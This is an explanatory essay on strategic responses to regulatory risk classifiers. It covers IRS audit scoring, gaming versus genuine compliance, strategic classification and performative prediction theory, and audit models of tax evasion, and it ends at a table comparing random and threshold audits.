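# How people and firms respond to the classifiers that regulate them, and what this does to accuracy

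## Scores, checks and the two ways of responding

Tax agencies, benefit offices and other regulators have far more cases than their staff can check, and many use statistical scores to decide where to look. About 27.8 million sole proprietors filed US tax returns for 2019, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) attributes about $80 billion a year in unpaid tax to income that sole proprietors don't report. In fiscal year 2016, the agency's field revenue agents closed about 103,000 examinations of individual returns of all kinds, according to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the IRS.

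A regulated actor is a person or firm that must follow a rule and whose cases the enforcing body scores. A classifier is a method, usually learned from past cases, for sorting those actors into groups such as "check" and "clear". Regulated actors notice what attracts a check, and some respond by changing only the information that goes into the score, while others start to comply. Both responses change how accurate the score is. The practical question is whether a regulator can design a classifier under which actors gain more by complying than by appearing to comply.

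### From past cases to a list of returns

Dana, an imaginary self-employed electrician in the United States, reports $90,000 of turnover and claims $14,000 for travel. Since 1969 the IRS has scored individual returns like Dana's with a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF.

Under its National Research Program, the IRS audits a random sample of returns to establish their true state, and staff use the results to update the formula. The formula's inputs are features, which are pieces of information about a case. Here they are lines from the return, ratios between lines, and combinations of them. The output is a risk score, a single number for how likely a significant change in tax is. If returns with high travel claims were often wrong in the random sample, Dana's claim raises the score. The IRS ranks Dana's return only against others in the same class, because scores from different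 classes are not comparable.

A threshold then sets the score or reported value at which treatment changes. Until November 2014, the division that audits small businesses set a national minimum DIF score; since then it has set cut-offs for each area and class. Experienced examiners review the returns above the cut-off, starting with the highest scores. They discard those that do not merit an audit and mark the issues to pursue in the rest. Audit groups then take the highest-scoring returns that remain as they have room. TIGTA reported that, of the DIF returns these groups disposed of in fiscal 2016, they closed 30% without an examination. The threshold that matters to Dana therefore depends on staffing as well as on the formula.

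Newer tools divide the work in the same way. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes most of the IRS's compliance models as producing a score or recommendation, after which an official decides. But some of them work quite differently internally. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a model that now picks the issues on DIF-selected returns and is trained without audit results. It uses the whole year's individual returns to compute an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in, and it assigns a line a higher risk the further the reported amount is from the expected one. If returns like Dana's imply $5,000 of travel, the $14,000 claim will probably be among the three issues suggested to the examiner, who is free to ignore them.

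### Hits, false alarms and missed violations

Suppose a tax office scores 100 sole traders and checks the 20 with the highest scores. Suppose also that an observer knows the truth about all 100 traders.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not checked | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The hit rate, the share of checked cases in which the office finds a violation, is 12 of 20, or 60%. Checking 20 traders at random would find 4 violations on average, so using the score triples the number found. The 8 compliant traders who are audited are false alarms, and they make up 10% of all compliant traders. The 8 violators whom nobody checks are missed violations, 40% of all violators. The classifier puts 84 of the 100 cases in the right group, only 4 more than the 80 that a rule clearing everybody would get right.

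Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. If the next 20 traders on the list include 4 violators, checking 40 traders instead of 20 cuts missed violations from 8 to 4, but it raises false alarms from 8 to 24 and lowers the hit rate from 60% to 40%.

An honest business can look very suspicious. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) publishes the normal cost ratios for each trade. The ATO's *What it means to be outside the benchmark range* gives the example of Belinda, a shoe retailer whose cost of sales is 40% of turnover, while similar shops report 51–59%. Unrecorded or mislabelled costs could produce such a low figure, but Belinda's is low because she buys stock cheaply. Any model that measures distance from the norm will raise false alarms about some businesses because they are good at what they do.

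All these rates depend on what counts as a violation. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities*, from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), reports that the UK tax authority believes 55% of small companies may be filing incorrect returns, but the figure falls to 34% if one counts only errors that hide more than £1,000 of tax. The IRS uses a strict measure, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end without any adjustment, or roughly 100% minus the hit rate. TIGTA found that in fiscal 2016, 12% of DIF-selected audits by revenue agents ended in no change, against 13% in the random programme. By this measure the score did little better than random selection, probably because an adjustment of any size counts as a hit and most returns fail a test that strict.

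Ranking classifiers by the money they bring in gives yet another order. Audit yield is the money an audit recovers directly, before any effect on later behaviour. TIGTA reported in 2025 that a new model the IRS had piloted for selecting individual returns was expected to bring in more tax per hour of examination than DIF, but also to produce more audits that found nothing. Management had not decided whether to deploy it. Whether the model is more accurate than DIF depends on which of these two measures is used.

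### Gaming and genuine change

Suppose $9,000 of Dana's travel claim is really for family holidays, and Dana learns that large travel claims draw audits. Next year Dana could reduce the travel line to $5,000 in two ways. The first is to spread the same $9,000 over materials, telephone and repairs. No line would stand out and the score would fall, but the tax return would be as false as before. This is gaming, or cosmetic compliance, which means changing features to get a better result while the underlying compliance stays the same. The second is to stop claiming the holidays. This is genuine change, a response that improves the underlying compliance.

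Welfare claimants can respond in the same two ways. A benefit office might use a score that rises when records show a second adult at a claimant's address, because undeclared partners often have undeclared wages. A claimant with an undeclared partner can game the score by having the partner's post sent to a relative, or make a genuine change by declaring the partner's wages and accepting a smaller payment.

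Computer scientists usually distinguish gaming from genuine change by which features change. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, separates causal features, where a change alters the actor's true standing, from proxy features, where it does not. Studying more makes a student a better candidate, but opening more credit card accounts does not make a borrower more creditworthy. The distinction is useful but does not settle Dana's case, because the same number on the form can fall through either gaming or genuine change, depending on the action behind it.

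How easy gaming is depends a good deal on who supplies the information. GAO has found that people report income most accurately where an employer or other third party also reports it to the IRS. No third party reports what Dana earns from cash jobs.

Many responses fall between the two. Another of the ATO's illustrative cases is Robert, a plumber whose expenses come to 120% of turnover, against a normal range of 75–86%. Robert checks his records, finds that he has wrongly included $240,000 of his own salary and pension contributions, and files an amended return, which brings the ratio down to 85.97%. This corrects a mistake and so belongs with genuine change, even though Robert never intended to cheat. But a careful cheat would also file a revised figure just inside the limit, and only a check of Robert's records could distinguish the two.

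Legal avoidance, which satisfies the wording of a tax law but defeats its purpose, is harder to categorize. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, counts avoidance as part of the tax gap, the difference between the tax it expects and the tax it receives. HMRC's *Tax gaps* lists avoidance separately from evasion, error and disputes over legal interpretation. A trader who switches from evasion to avoidance stops breaking the law but may pay no more tax than before. Whether the switch is gaming depends on whether it is judged by the law's wording or its purpose, and researchers should say which they mean but often don't.

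### Three meanings of accuracy

Accuracy on past data is the easiest kind to report. An agency runs the classifier over old cases whose outcome it knows and counts the correct answers. The people in those cases were not yet responding to the new score. The IRS tested a model for companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million this way, then launched it in 2021 without a randomised trial. TIGTA concluded in 2025 that the IRS could not readily demonstrate that its AI models were improving examinations in real-world conditions.

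Accuracy on people who have responded can be very different. Go back to the 100 traders, and let 6 of the 12 violators whom the office would have caught learn what raises the score. If all 6 game it, they drop off the list and 6 compliant traders with the next-highest scores replace them. The office finds 6 violations in 20 checks, and missed violations rise from 8 to 14. If all 6 comply instead, the same 6 compliant traders move up and the office again finds 6 violations in 20 checks. But the total number of violations has fallen from 20 to 14, and missed violations stay at 8. The share of cases in the right group goes from 84% to 72% with gaming and to 78% with genuine change. So accuracy can fall because a policy worked. (The formal models treat all this as a game in which the regulator announces a rule and the actors then choose their features.)

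The office sees only its accuracy on checked cases, where the hit rate falls from 60% to 30% in both versions. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a regulator learns the truth only about cases that someone chose to check. For the office, the whole "not checked" row in the table above would be blank. The summary chapter of HMRC's *Tax gaps* likewise distinguishes checks on randomly selected taxpayers, which staff can scale up to the whole population, from risk-based checks, which do not represent the population and need statistical correction.

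The way returns are selected for audit can distort even a careful evaluation of a score. In 2019, TIGTA sorted audited returns by DIF score and found that in 7 of 11 classes the top-scoring group did not bring in the highest average assessment. Examiners had already screened the returns by hand, and TIGTA conceded that the result might not hold for high-scoring returns in general. The IRS rejected TIGTA's criticism of the formula, citing its random-audit data.

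Selective labels do further harm when staff retrain the classifier on newer cases, which may already reflect people's responses to the old one. If staff treat unchecked returns as clean, the 14 missed violators go into the new training data as examples of compliance. Random audits are the usual remedy, but agencies do not always have enough of them. According to an IRS account, staff first fitted a score for unreported income to audits of 1974 returns and later updated it with 1985 returns. More recently, IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits and perhaps too little outcome data to retrain models reliably.

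### Two warnings from the 1970s

Economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique, made a year later by the American economist Robert Lucas, is that nobody can safely predict the effect of a new policy from relationships estimated under an old one, because people's decisions took the old policy into account and will change with the new one.

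In Dana's case, Goodhart's law predicts that travel claims will stop indicating false returns once auditors target them. The Lucas critique explains why, and it implies that an analyst would instead have to model the choice Dana faces, with its possible gains and losses. Neither predicts whether Dana will hide holidays in other lines of the return or stop claiming them, because either response by electricians would weaken the link between travel claims and violations.

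### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can be used to work out what follows from stated assumptions, including that some goal is out of reach, but not to test whether those assumptions hold. In most models, actors know the classifier fully and respond in whatever way serves them best. Podimata defends full knowledge as a way to study the worst case but concedes that it is far from reality. Not everyone is calculating, either. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 35% of the UK tax gap to failure to take reasonable care and 16% to error, compared with 12% to evasion.

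In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people to different rules at random, so a difference in behaviour must come from the rule or from chance. If they also design the task, they know the truth about every participant, which removes the problem of selective labels. These experiments are less realistic, though, because the stakes are usually small and participants have no professional advice. Regulators can also randomise, but what they learn depends on what they compare. The IRS tested its issue-picking model against human screeners in a controlled pilot, which can show whether the model or the screeners choose better, but not how taxpayers would react.

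Field data come from real taxpayers and claimants with money at risk. A common sign of a response is bunching, an unusual concentration of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. Bunching is good evidence that people react to the threshold, but by itself it cannot show whether they changed their conduct or their paperwork. Robert's honest 85.97% would look the same in the data as a forged one. To attribute a change to the classifier, researchers also need a comparison group that did not face it, and agencies rarely arrange one.

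Case reports from inspectors, courts, journalists or the agencies themselves show that something can happen, and often exactly how, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The ATO's *How we use business performance benchmarks* describes a supermarket with a cost ratio of 88%, when the normal range for its trade is 71–77%. Auditors found years of unreconciled sales records, and the owners had to pay more than $275,000 in tax and $44,000 in penalties. The ATO chose this case to explain its method, and it doesn't say how many supermarkets outside that range had their books in order.

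## How much accuracy is lost when people respond

The standard formal model of this problem, from computer science, is the two-move game in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The regulator first publishes a classifier. Each person may then change the features it uses, at a cost that depends on where the person starts and ends. People make the change only if it costs less than they gain from a better result. Their true status, which computer scientists call the label, stays the same whatever they do, so every response in this model is gaming. The regulator wants to put as many people as possible in the group where their original features belong. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move knowing that the follower will see it and respond.

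For example, suppose a tax office deals with traders whose true compliance is spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, and 60 or more counts as compliant. The office clears every trader whose paperwork shows at least a cut-off number of points and checks the rest. Clearance is worth $1,000 to a trader, and each point faked on the paperwork costs $50, perhaps in fees for better-looking records. It is therefore worth faking at most 20 points.

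If nobody responded, a cut-off of 60 would sort every trader correctly. Once traders respond, everyone whose true compliance is between 40 and 60 fakes their way up to 60, and the office wrongly clears 20% of all traders. If the office instead publishes a cut-off of 80, traders below 60 don't try to reach it because doing so would cost them at least $1,000, but those between 60 and 80 do reach it. The office then clears exactly the compliant 40%.

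Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result for separable costs. Costs are separable when each set of features has its own cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference. Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The regulator can then rank people by the cost of reaching the features they display, and only has to choose a cut-off. Their algorithm takes past cases with known labels, works out who would reach each possible cut-off, and picks the cut-off with the fewest errors. With enough cases, the error rate of the chosen cut-off gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any published rule could achieve.

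The lowest achievable error rate can be above zero. If violators can display the same features as compliant people just as easily, no rule can distinguish the two groups. When the cost function is not separable, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP, an open question.

### What honest traders pay

At a cut-off of 80, half of the compliant traders must fake points to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to a qualified person of getting the right result. Compliant traders who score between 60 and 80 pay $500 on average and those above 80 pay nothing, so the social burden here is $250.

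Milli and colleagues show that higher accuracy under gaming can require a higher social burden. They assume that moving to features that suggest a higher chance of being qualified takes money or effort, that longer moves take more, and that moving down takes neither. Under these assumptions, every classifier is equivalent to a cut-off on the probability of being qualified. If nobody games, the most accurate cut-off is 50%. If people do game, the most accurate cut-off is at least 50%, and any rule more accurate than the 50% cut-off also imposes a higher social burden. The extra accuracy comes from raising the cut-off out of reach of unqualified people, which also puts it further from qualified people who were near it.

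In the example, a cut-off *c* between 60 and 80 misclassifies (80 − *c*) percent of traders and costs each compliant trader an average of $50 × (*c* − 60)² / 80. The last two columns of the table are for a variation in which only half of the traders can fake.

| Cut-off | Misjudged, if all can fake | Average cost to a compliant trader, if all can fake | Wrongly cleared, if half can fake | Wrongly checked, if half can fake |
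|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | $0 | 10% | 0% |
| 65 | 15% | $16 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 70 | 10% | $63 | 5% | 5% |
| 75 | 5% | $141 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 80 | 0% | $250 | 0% | 10% |

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 halves the error rate and costs $63 per compliant trader. Raising it from 70 to 80 eliminates the remaining errors but costs three times as much. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong clearance does. If each one costs the public $500, the total of that harm and the compliant traders' costs is lowest at a cut-off of 70. If each costs $1,000 or more, the office should raise the cut-off to 80. Milli and colleagues make the same point about earlier research, which had mostly looked at the two extremes of ignoring gaming and maximising accuracy regardless of the burden on the people being scored.

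### When only some people can fake

Faking often takes money, time or a good accountant, which not everyone has. Suppose half of the traders at every level of compliance can't fake at all. At a cut-off of 60, the office wrongly clears the fakers between 40 and 60, who make up 10% of all traders. At 80, it judges all the fakers correctly but wrongly checks the traders between 60 and 80 who can't fake, who also make up 10%. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 80 replaces wrong clearances with an equal number of wrong checks, so the error rate is 10% throughout that range. No cut-off outside it gives a lower error rate.

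Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups, one of which can always fake at least as easily as the other. The regulator must use one rule for both, as the law often requires. They prove that any rule worth considering errs by wrongly accepting some people from the group that fakes more easily and wrongly rejecting some from the other. The flat 10% depends on an even spread of compliance, equal groups, equally serious errors and every point being equally hard to fake. If points get easier to fake higher up the scale, the lowest cut-off in the range produces the fewest errors, and if they get harder, the highest does.

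In this example, the office loses accuracy because the two groups differ in how much they can fake, and a single cut-off can allow for only one amount of faking. If the disadvantaged half could fake 10 points instead of none, every cut-off from 70 to 80 would misjudge 5% of traders. If they could fake 20, like the other half, a cut-off of 80 would misjudge nobody.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group that finds faking expensive can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the office uses a cut-off of 60 and pays enough of the disadvantaged half's costs for them to fake up to 10 points. Its most accurate cut-offs now start at 70, so it raises the cut-off to 70 and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Subsidised traders between 60 and 70 used to get clearance for nothing and now have to pay part of the cost of reaching 70. Nobody else in their group gains anything. The other half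 also lose, because they now have to reach 70 instead of 60.

*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) later gave an efficient algorithm for finding a near-optimal rule when a few groups have different separable costs and those costs meet some further conditions. Even the best single rule can make errors.

### Why easily faked features should get less weight

Real scores usually combine many features. In the simplest version, the regulator multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score of βx, where x is the list of features and β the list of weights. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, combine this rule with quadratic costs, under which each further unit of faking costs more than the last. A person whose natural features are x then chooses the displayed features x′ that maximise

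βx′ − ½(x′ − x)ᵀC(x′ − x).

The matrix C holds the costs. Its diagonal entries give the difficulty of faking each feature, and the other entries allow for cases where faking one feature makes another cheaper or dearer to fake. People stop faking when one more unit would cost as much as it gains them, which happens when β = C(x′ − x). Rearranging gives their response:

x′ = x + C⁻¹β.

With a single feature, people shift it by its weight divided by its cost. If two features both have a weight of 6, and their costs are 2 and 12, people will inflate the first by 3 units and the second by half a unit.

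If C is the same for everyone, so is the shift, and the regulator can simply subtract it. As with the cut-offs, accuracy suffers only when people differ in how much they fake. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build their model around this difference. In their model a person displays

x = η + mβg,

where η is the person's natural level, which the regulator wants to know, g is the person's gaming ability, and m is how easy the feature is to fake in general. A high x can mean a high η or a high g. The more weight the regulator gives the feature, the more of the variation in x comes from gaming ability.

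Suppose m = 1, and natural levels and gaming ability are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the regulator puts a weight of β on the feature and subtracts the average amount of faking, its mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from using the feature too little, and the second is the noise from unequal faking. A weight of 1 would give no error if nobody gamed, but with gaming it gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the feature. If the regulator keeps re-estimating the weight until it fits the data people produce in response, the weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

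The regulator does better with a weight slightly below 0.68, the weight that fits the data. The fit at 0.68 is already as good as possible, so a small reduction in the weight hardly worsens it but immediately reduces faking, which makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the regulator should commit to using the data less than the data seem to justify. This commitment may be hard to keep, because a new regression run while the weight is 0.59 will give a weight of 0.74. A regulator that adopts the new estimate each time will drift back to 0.68 and do worse.

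The easier a feature is to fake, the less weight it should get. If m is 3 instead of 1, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.33. Frankel and Kartik expect the same to hold when there are several features. In their example, a credit score should rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they currently use, if the history is harder to fake. Similarly, a tax authority would rely more on income that an employer also reports and less on a trader's own travel claims. Björkegren and colleagues build this principle into their estimation method, which chooses the weights that will fit best after people have shifted their features. They tested the method in a field experiment in Kenya.

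The best weight can be higher than the one that ignores gaming when people with lower natural levels tend to be better at gaming, though it is still lower than any positive weight at which repeated re-estimation would settle. Frankel and Kartik give the example of unscrupulous online sellers, who may both offer worse products and buy more fake reviews. The same could be true of tax, with the least compliant traders faking the most. The advice to lower the weight can also reverse if the regulator cares about gaming ability for its own sake or wants people to raise the feature.

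### Retraining on data that people have already changed

A regulator can retrain its classifier as new cases come in instead of working out the best rule in advance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyze this process theoretically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. Each classifier then produces its own population of cases as people respond to it, and retraining finds the rule that best fits the population produced by the previous rule. A rule is stable if retraining on its own population gives the same rule. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is measured on the population it produces. Hardt and colleagues look for the optimal rule in strategic classification, but a stable rule may be a different one.

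Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the furthest that the population can move, on average, when the rule changes by one unit. The curvature μ measures how sharply the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, rises as the rule moves away from the best fit. The smoothness L limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues (who write γ for μ and β for L) prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

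ε < μ / L.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εL/μ. If that ratio is one half, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

Frankel and Kartik's formula shows both outcomes. With m = 1, a regulator that starts with a weight of 1 and retrains repeatedly gets weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, which gradually converge to 0.68. With m = 3, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13 forever. The high weight leads to so much faking that the feature looks nearly worthless in the new data. The regulator then cuts the weight, people stop faking, and the feature looks trustworthy again.

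*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the conditions fails. Even when all the conditions are met, retraining gets closer to the stable rule without reaching it in a finite number of rounds, so in practice analysts stop when the changes become small. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that if a regulator trains on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, retraining converges to a stable rule in a wider range of problems, and often faster.

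But a stable rule may still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable rule is at most 2Kε/μ from an optimal one, where K measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. Retraining therefore ends up close to the best rule if people respond only a little, but the bound allows a large gap if they respond a lot. The bound also requires a loss that curves smoothly, so it doesn't apply to a simple count of errors, as in the cut-off example.

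The example shows how retraining can get stuck. Suppose again that everyone can fake 20 points, and that the office starts with a cut-off of 60 and somehow learns afterwards which traders are compliant. It finds that nearly all of the large group displaying exactly 60 are non-compliant, while everyone above 60 is compliant, so it raises the cut-off to 61. Now everyone between 41 and 61 displays 61, and 19 in 20 of them are non-compliant, so the office raises the cut-off again. This continues until the cut-off reaches 70, when half of the group at the cut-off are compliant. Excluding that group would correct 10 errors per 100 traders and create 10 new ones, so the office has no reason to raise the cut-off further. It is left with a 10% error rate, although a cut-off of 80 would produce no errors.

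If the office moved the cut-off to 80, the compliant traders in the group would follow and the others would give up. Data collected at 70 can't show this, because all of it comes from traders who were aiming for 70. The office would need either an estimate of what faking costs or an experiment with a much higher cut-off. Even staying at 70 takes care, because nobody displays a value between 50 and 70. Every cut-off in that gap fits the data equally well, so software that picks the middle would send the office back to 60, where it would have to start again.

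### Hiding or randomising the rule

Regulators often try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted, but they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. Firms usually combine periodic retraining with secrecy. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this retraining can perform badly and converge slowly or not at all.

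*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies what happens when people know the past rules but not the current one. People arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly older rules lose weight. The regulator tries to make as few mistakes as possible in total. Compared with publishing the rule, hiding it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same displayed features. In the cut-off example, counted in whole points, that number is 21, because traders at any score from 60 to 80 can display 80.

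This is partly because hiding the rule makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. When the rule is public, people who can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the regulator sees them as they are. When people have to guess, some of them change their features for nothing, and the regulator learns less from each case.

A regulator can gain from secrecy despite the worst-case result. If the office secretly sets the cut-off just above 60 while traders believe it is still 60, it catches nearly all the fakers and misjudges almost nobody. But this advantage fades if the office keeps raising the cut-off by a point a year and traders learn each year's cut-off a year late. The error rate then rises by about one percentage point a year until it reaches 10%. A larger secret change can be worse than publishing from the start. If the office secretly moves the cut-off from 60 to 80, compliant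 traders between 60 and 80 think they are safe and do nothing, so the office wrongly checks all of them, 20% of all traders. If it had published the new cut-off, it would have misjudged nobody.

Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the cost of gaming. In the cut-off example, the office could replace the fixed cut-off with a lottery in which a trader's chance of clearance rises from zero at 50 displayed points to certainty at 70. Each extra point would raise the chance of a $1,000 benefit by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50. A point also costs $50 to fake, so traders would have no reason to fake. The office would misjudge 5% of traders, the same as with a cut-off of 75, but the average compliant trader would lose only $63 from the lower chance of clearance, compared with $141 in faking costs under the fixed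 cut-off.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, are less encouraging about lotteries of this kind. They compare a regulator that draws a rule at random and keeps it hidden, so that people know only the odds, with one that announces the drawn rule before people respond. Citing earlier work, they report that announcing the draw is strictly better for a regulator that is learning as it goes. With a hidden draw, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of cases. With an announced draw, this excess can grow more slowly, so that it becomes negligible per case. The result probably differs from the lottery example because models of this type treat each change as either possible or impossible for a person. A possible change has no cost, so the regulator can't deter it by making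 the odds of acceptance rise gradually.

If the random draw is announced and some rule could judge everyone correctly, randomising reduces mistakes in short sequences of cases but not in long ones. Once the number of cases exceeds dΔ², any method can be forced to make on the order of dΔ mistakes, the same limit as without randomising. Here Δ is the largest number of changes available from any one position, and d measures how complicated the set of possible rules is. For cut-offs in whole points, d is about 6 and Δ about 20, so the advantage would be gone after about 2,400 cases, give or take a constant factor, and a tax agency passes that number very quickly.

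When no rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues improve on the best earlier guarantee. Their method's excess mistakes grow with the square root of the number of cases, rather than with its three-quarters power. Over 10,000 cases, that means about 100 excess mistakes instead of about 1,000, leaving aside other factors. To achieve this, the regulator must sometimes use rules from outside the set it is choosing among, which might be difficult for an agency that has to justify each rule it applies.

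### Doubts about knowledge, costs and rationality

Most of these results assume that people know the rule. Researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge, but according to Podimata none has become standard. In the cut-off example, not knowing the rule has the same effect as not being able to fake. A raised cut-off works only if honest people also know that they have to respond to it. If half of the traders haven't heard that the cut-off is now 80, the honest ones among them between 60 and 80 do nothing, and the office wrongly checks them.

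The assumption that the regulator knows how hard it is to fake may be even more important. If an office sets a cut-off of 80 because it believes traders can fake 20 points, it will wrongly check 10% of them if they can fake only 10, and wrongly clear 10% if they can fake 30. If nobody fakes at all, it will misjudge 20% of traders, while a cut-off of 60 would have misjudged none. Guarding against gaming that doesn't happen can therefore do as much damage as ignoring real gaming. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2023 result that when the regulator doesn't know which changes people can make, its mistakes in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of rules it is considering, which is about as bad as trying each rule in turn until it fails.

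Some evidence suggests that rough estimates of costs can be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They estimated what it would cost a spammer to change each of 15 features, such as the number of web links or words, and then made the true costs differ from those estimates. Their method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. However, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses by assuming they would respond perfectly, rather than observing real spammers, so the test doesn't show how spammers would really behave.

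Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that real people find the best response. Couto, Barsotti and Santos, in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, do not assume that they do. In their model, people and institutions such as banks copy others of their own kind who are doing better, with some randomness. Institutions set either a medium or a high threshold. Unqualified applicants either fake with little effort or improve with more, and qualified applicants either apply as they are or work to strengthen their application. When faking can beat the medium threshold, applicants end up either gaming it or spending too much effort to satisfy strict institutions. These are the same two problems as at cut-offs of 60 and 80, so they do not depend on people knowing the rule or calculating perfectly. Couto and colleagues also find that bad outcomes for applicants can become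 more common when there are fewer institutions. We cannot infer from this that taxpayers are worse off for facing only one tax office, because institutions in the model learn by copying their competitors, and a tax office has none.

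## The theory of audits: what changes when the regulator can check

In the models so far, the regulator can respond to faking only by changing the classifier, and a stricter cut-off costs honest people money too. With audits, the regulator can also pay to find out the truth about a case, and the penalties that follow fall mainly on people whose paperwork is false.

### The evader's choice

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a gamble. Taxpayers who hide income save the tax if they aren't audited and pay a penalty if they are. Suppose an audit always uncovers evasion, and the evader must then pay the tax plus a fine of half that amount. Someone who evades $1,000 in tax pays $1,500 if audited and nothing otherwise. If the chance of an audit is *p*, evasion costs $1,500 × *p* on average, while honesty costs $1,000. Evasion therefore saves money on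 average only when *p* is below two thirds.

Risk aversion changes this less than one might expect. Take a trader with an income of $50,000 who owes $10,000 in tax, and whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the money left over. If the chance of an audit is 50%, this trader evades the full $10,000. The amount evaded falls to $8,000 at 60% and $2,000 at 65%. The trader stops evading completely only when the chance reaches two thirds, because a small enough gamble is worth taking if it makes money on average.

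Real audit rates are far below two thirds. IRS field revenue agents did 103,000 audits in fiscal 2016, which would have covered fewer than 1 in 200 sole proprietors even if the agents had audited nobody else. In theory a higher penalty could make up for the low audit rate, but at an audit chance of 1 in 200, people who were caught would have to pay 200 times the tax they evaded in total. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) repeats a joke that such reasoning leads to recommending "hanging with probability zero". The paper's own model limits tax and fine together to a person's income.

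A risk score reduces the number of audits needed to deter evasion. Without one, an office has to audit about 667 of 1,000 taxpayers to deter them all. If a score narrows the field to 60 suspects who include every would-be evader, 40 audits are enough. The office must choose those 40 at random, because any suspects who knew they would not be audited would evade.

The saving depends on the list including every would-be evader. Those who are left off it, or who manipulate their scores to get off it, face no risk of an audit. Wrongly listing an honest taxpayer adds two thirds of the cost of an audit, while omitting an evader loses all the tax that person evades. An office unsure about another 30 taxpayers can cover them with 20 more audits, which is worthwhile if they would otherwise evade more than those audits cost.

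### Why the theory favours auditing low reports

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a threshold rule, under which the agency audits only people who report income below a threshold. They proved that random audits never do better than threshold rules and sometimes do worse. Sanchez and Sobel (1993), in *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies*, worked out which audit policy raises the most revenue when taxpayers are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. This policy divides reported incomes into at most three groups. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, use a simple version with two groups. The agency audits reports below a threshold just often enough to make a false report in that range pointless, and never audits the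 rest.

For example, suppose that 1,000 risk-neutral traders have incomes ranging evenly from zero to $100,000, that the tax rate is 20%, and that the office can afford 200 audits. The traders owe $10 million in total. If the office picks 200 traders at random, each faces a 20% chance of an audit, which is far too low to deter anyone, so they all report zero. If it instead audits each report below $30,000 with a probability of two thirds, the 300 traders who earn less than that report honestly, and auditing them uses all 200 audits. Everyone who earns more reports $30,000, the lowest income that is safe from audit.

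| | Random audits | Threshold of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 200 | 200 |
| Tax paid without an audit | $0 | $5.1 million |
| Audit yield, including fines | $3.0 million | $0 |
| Total collected | $3.0 million | $5.1 million |
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% |

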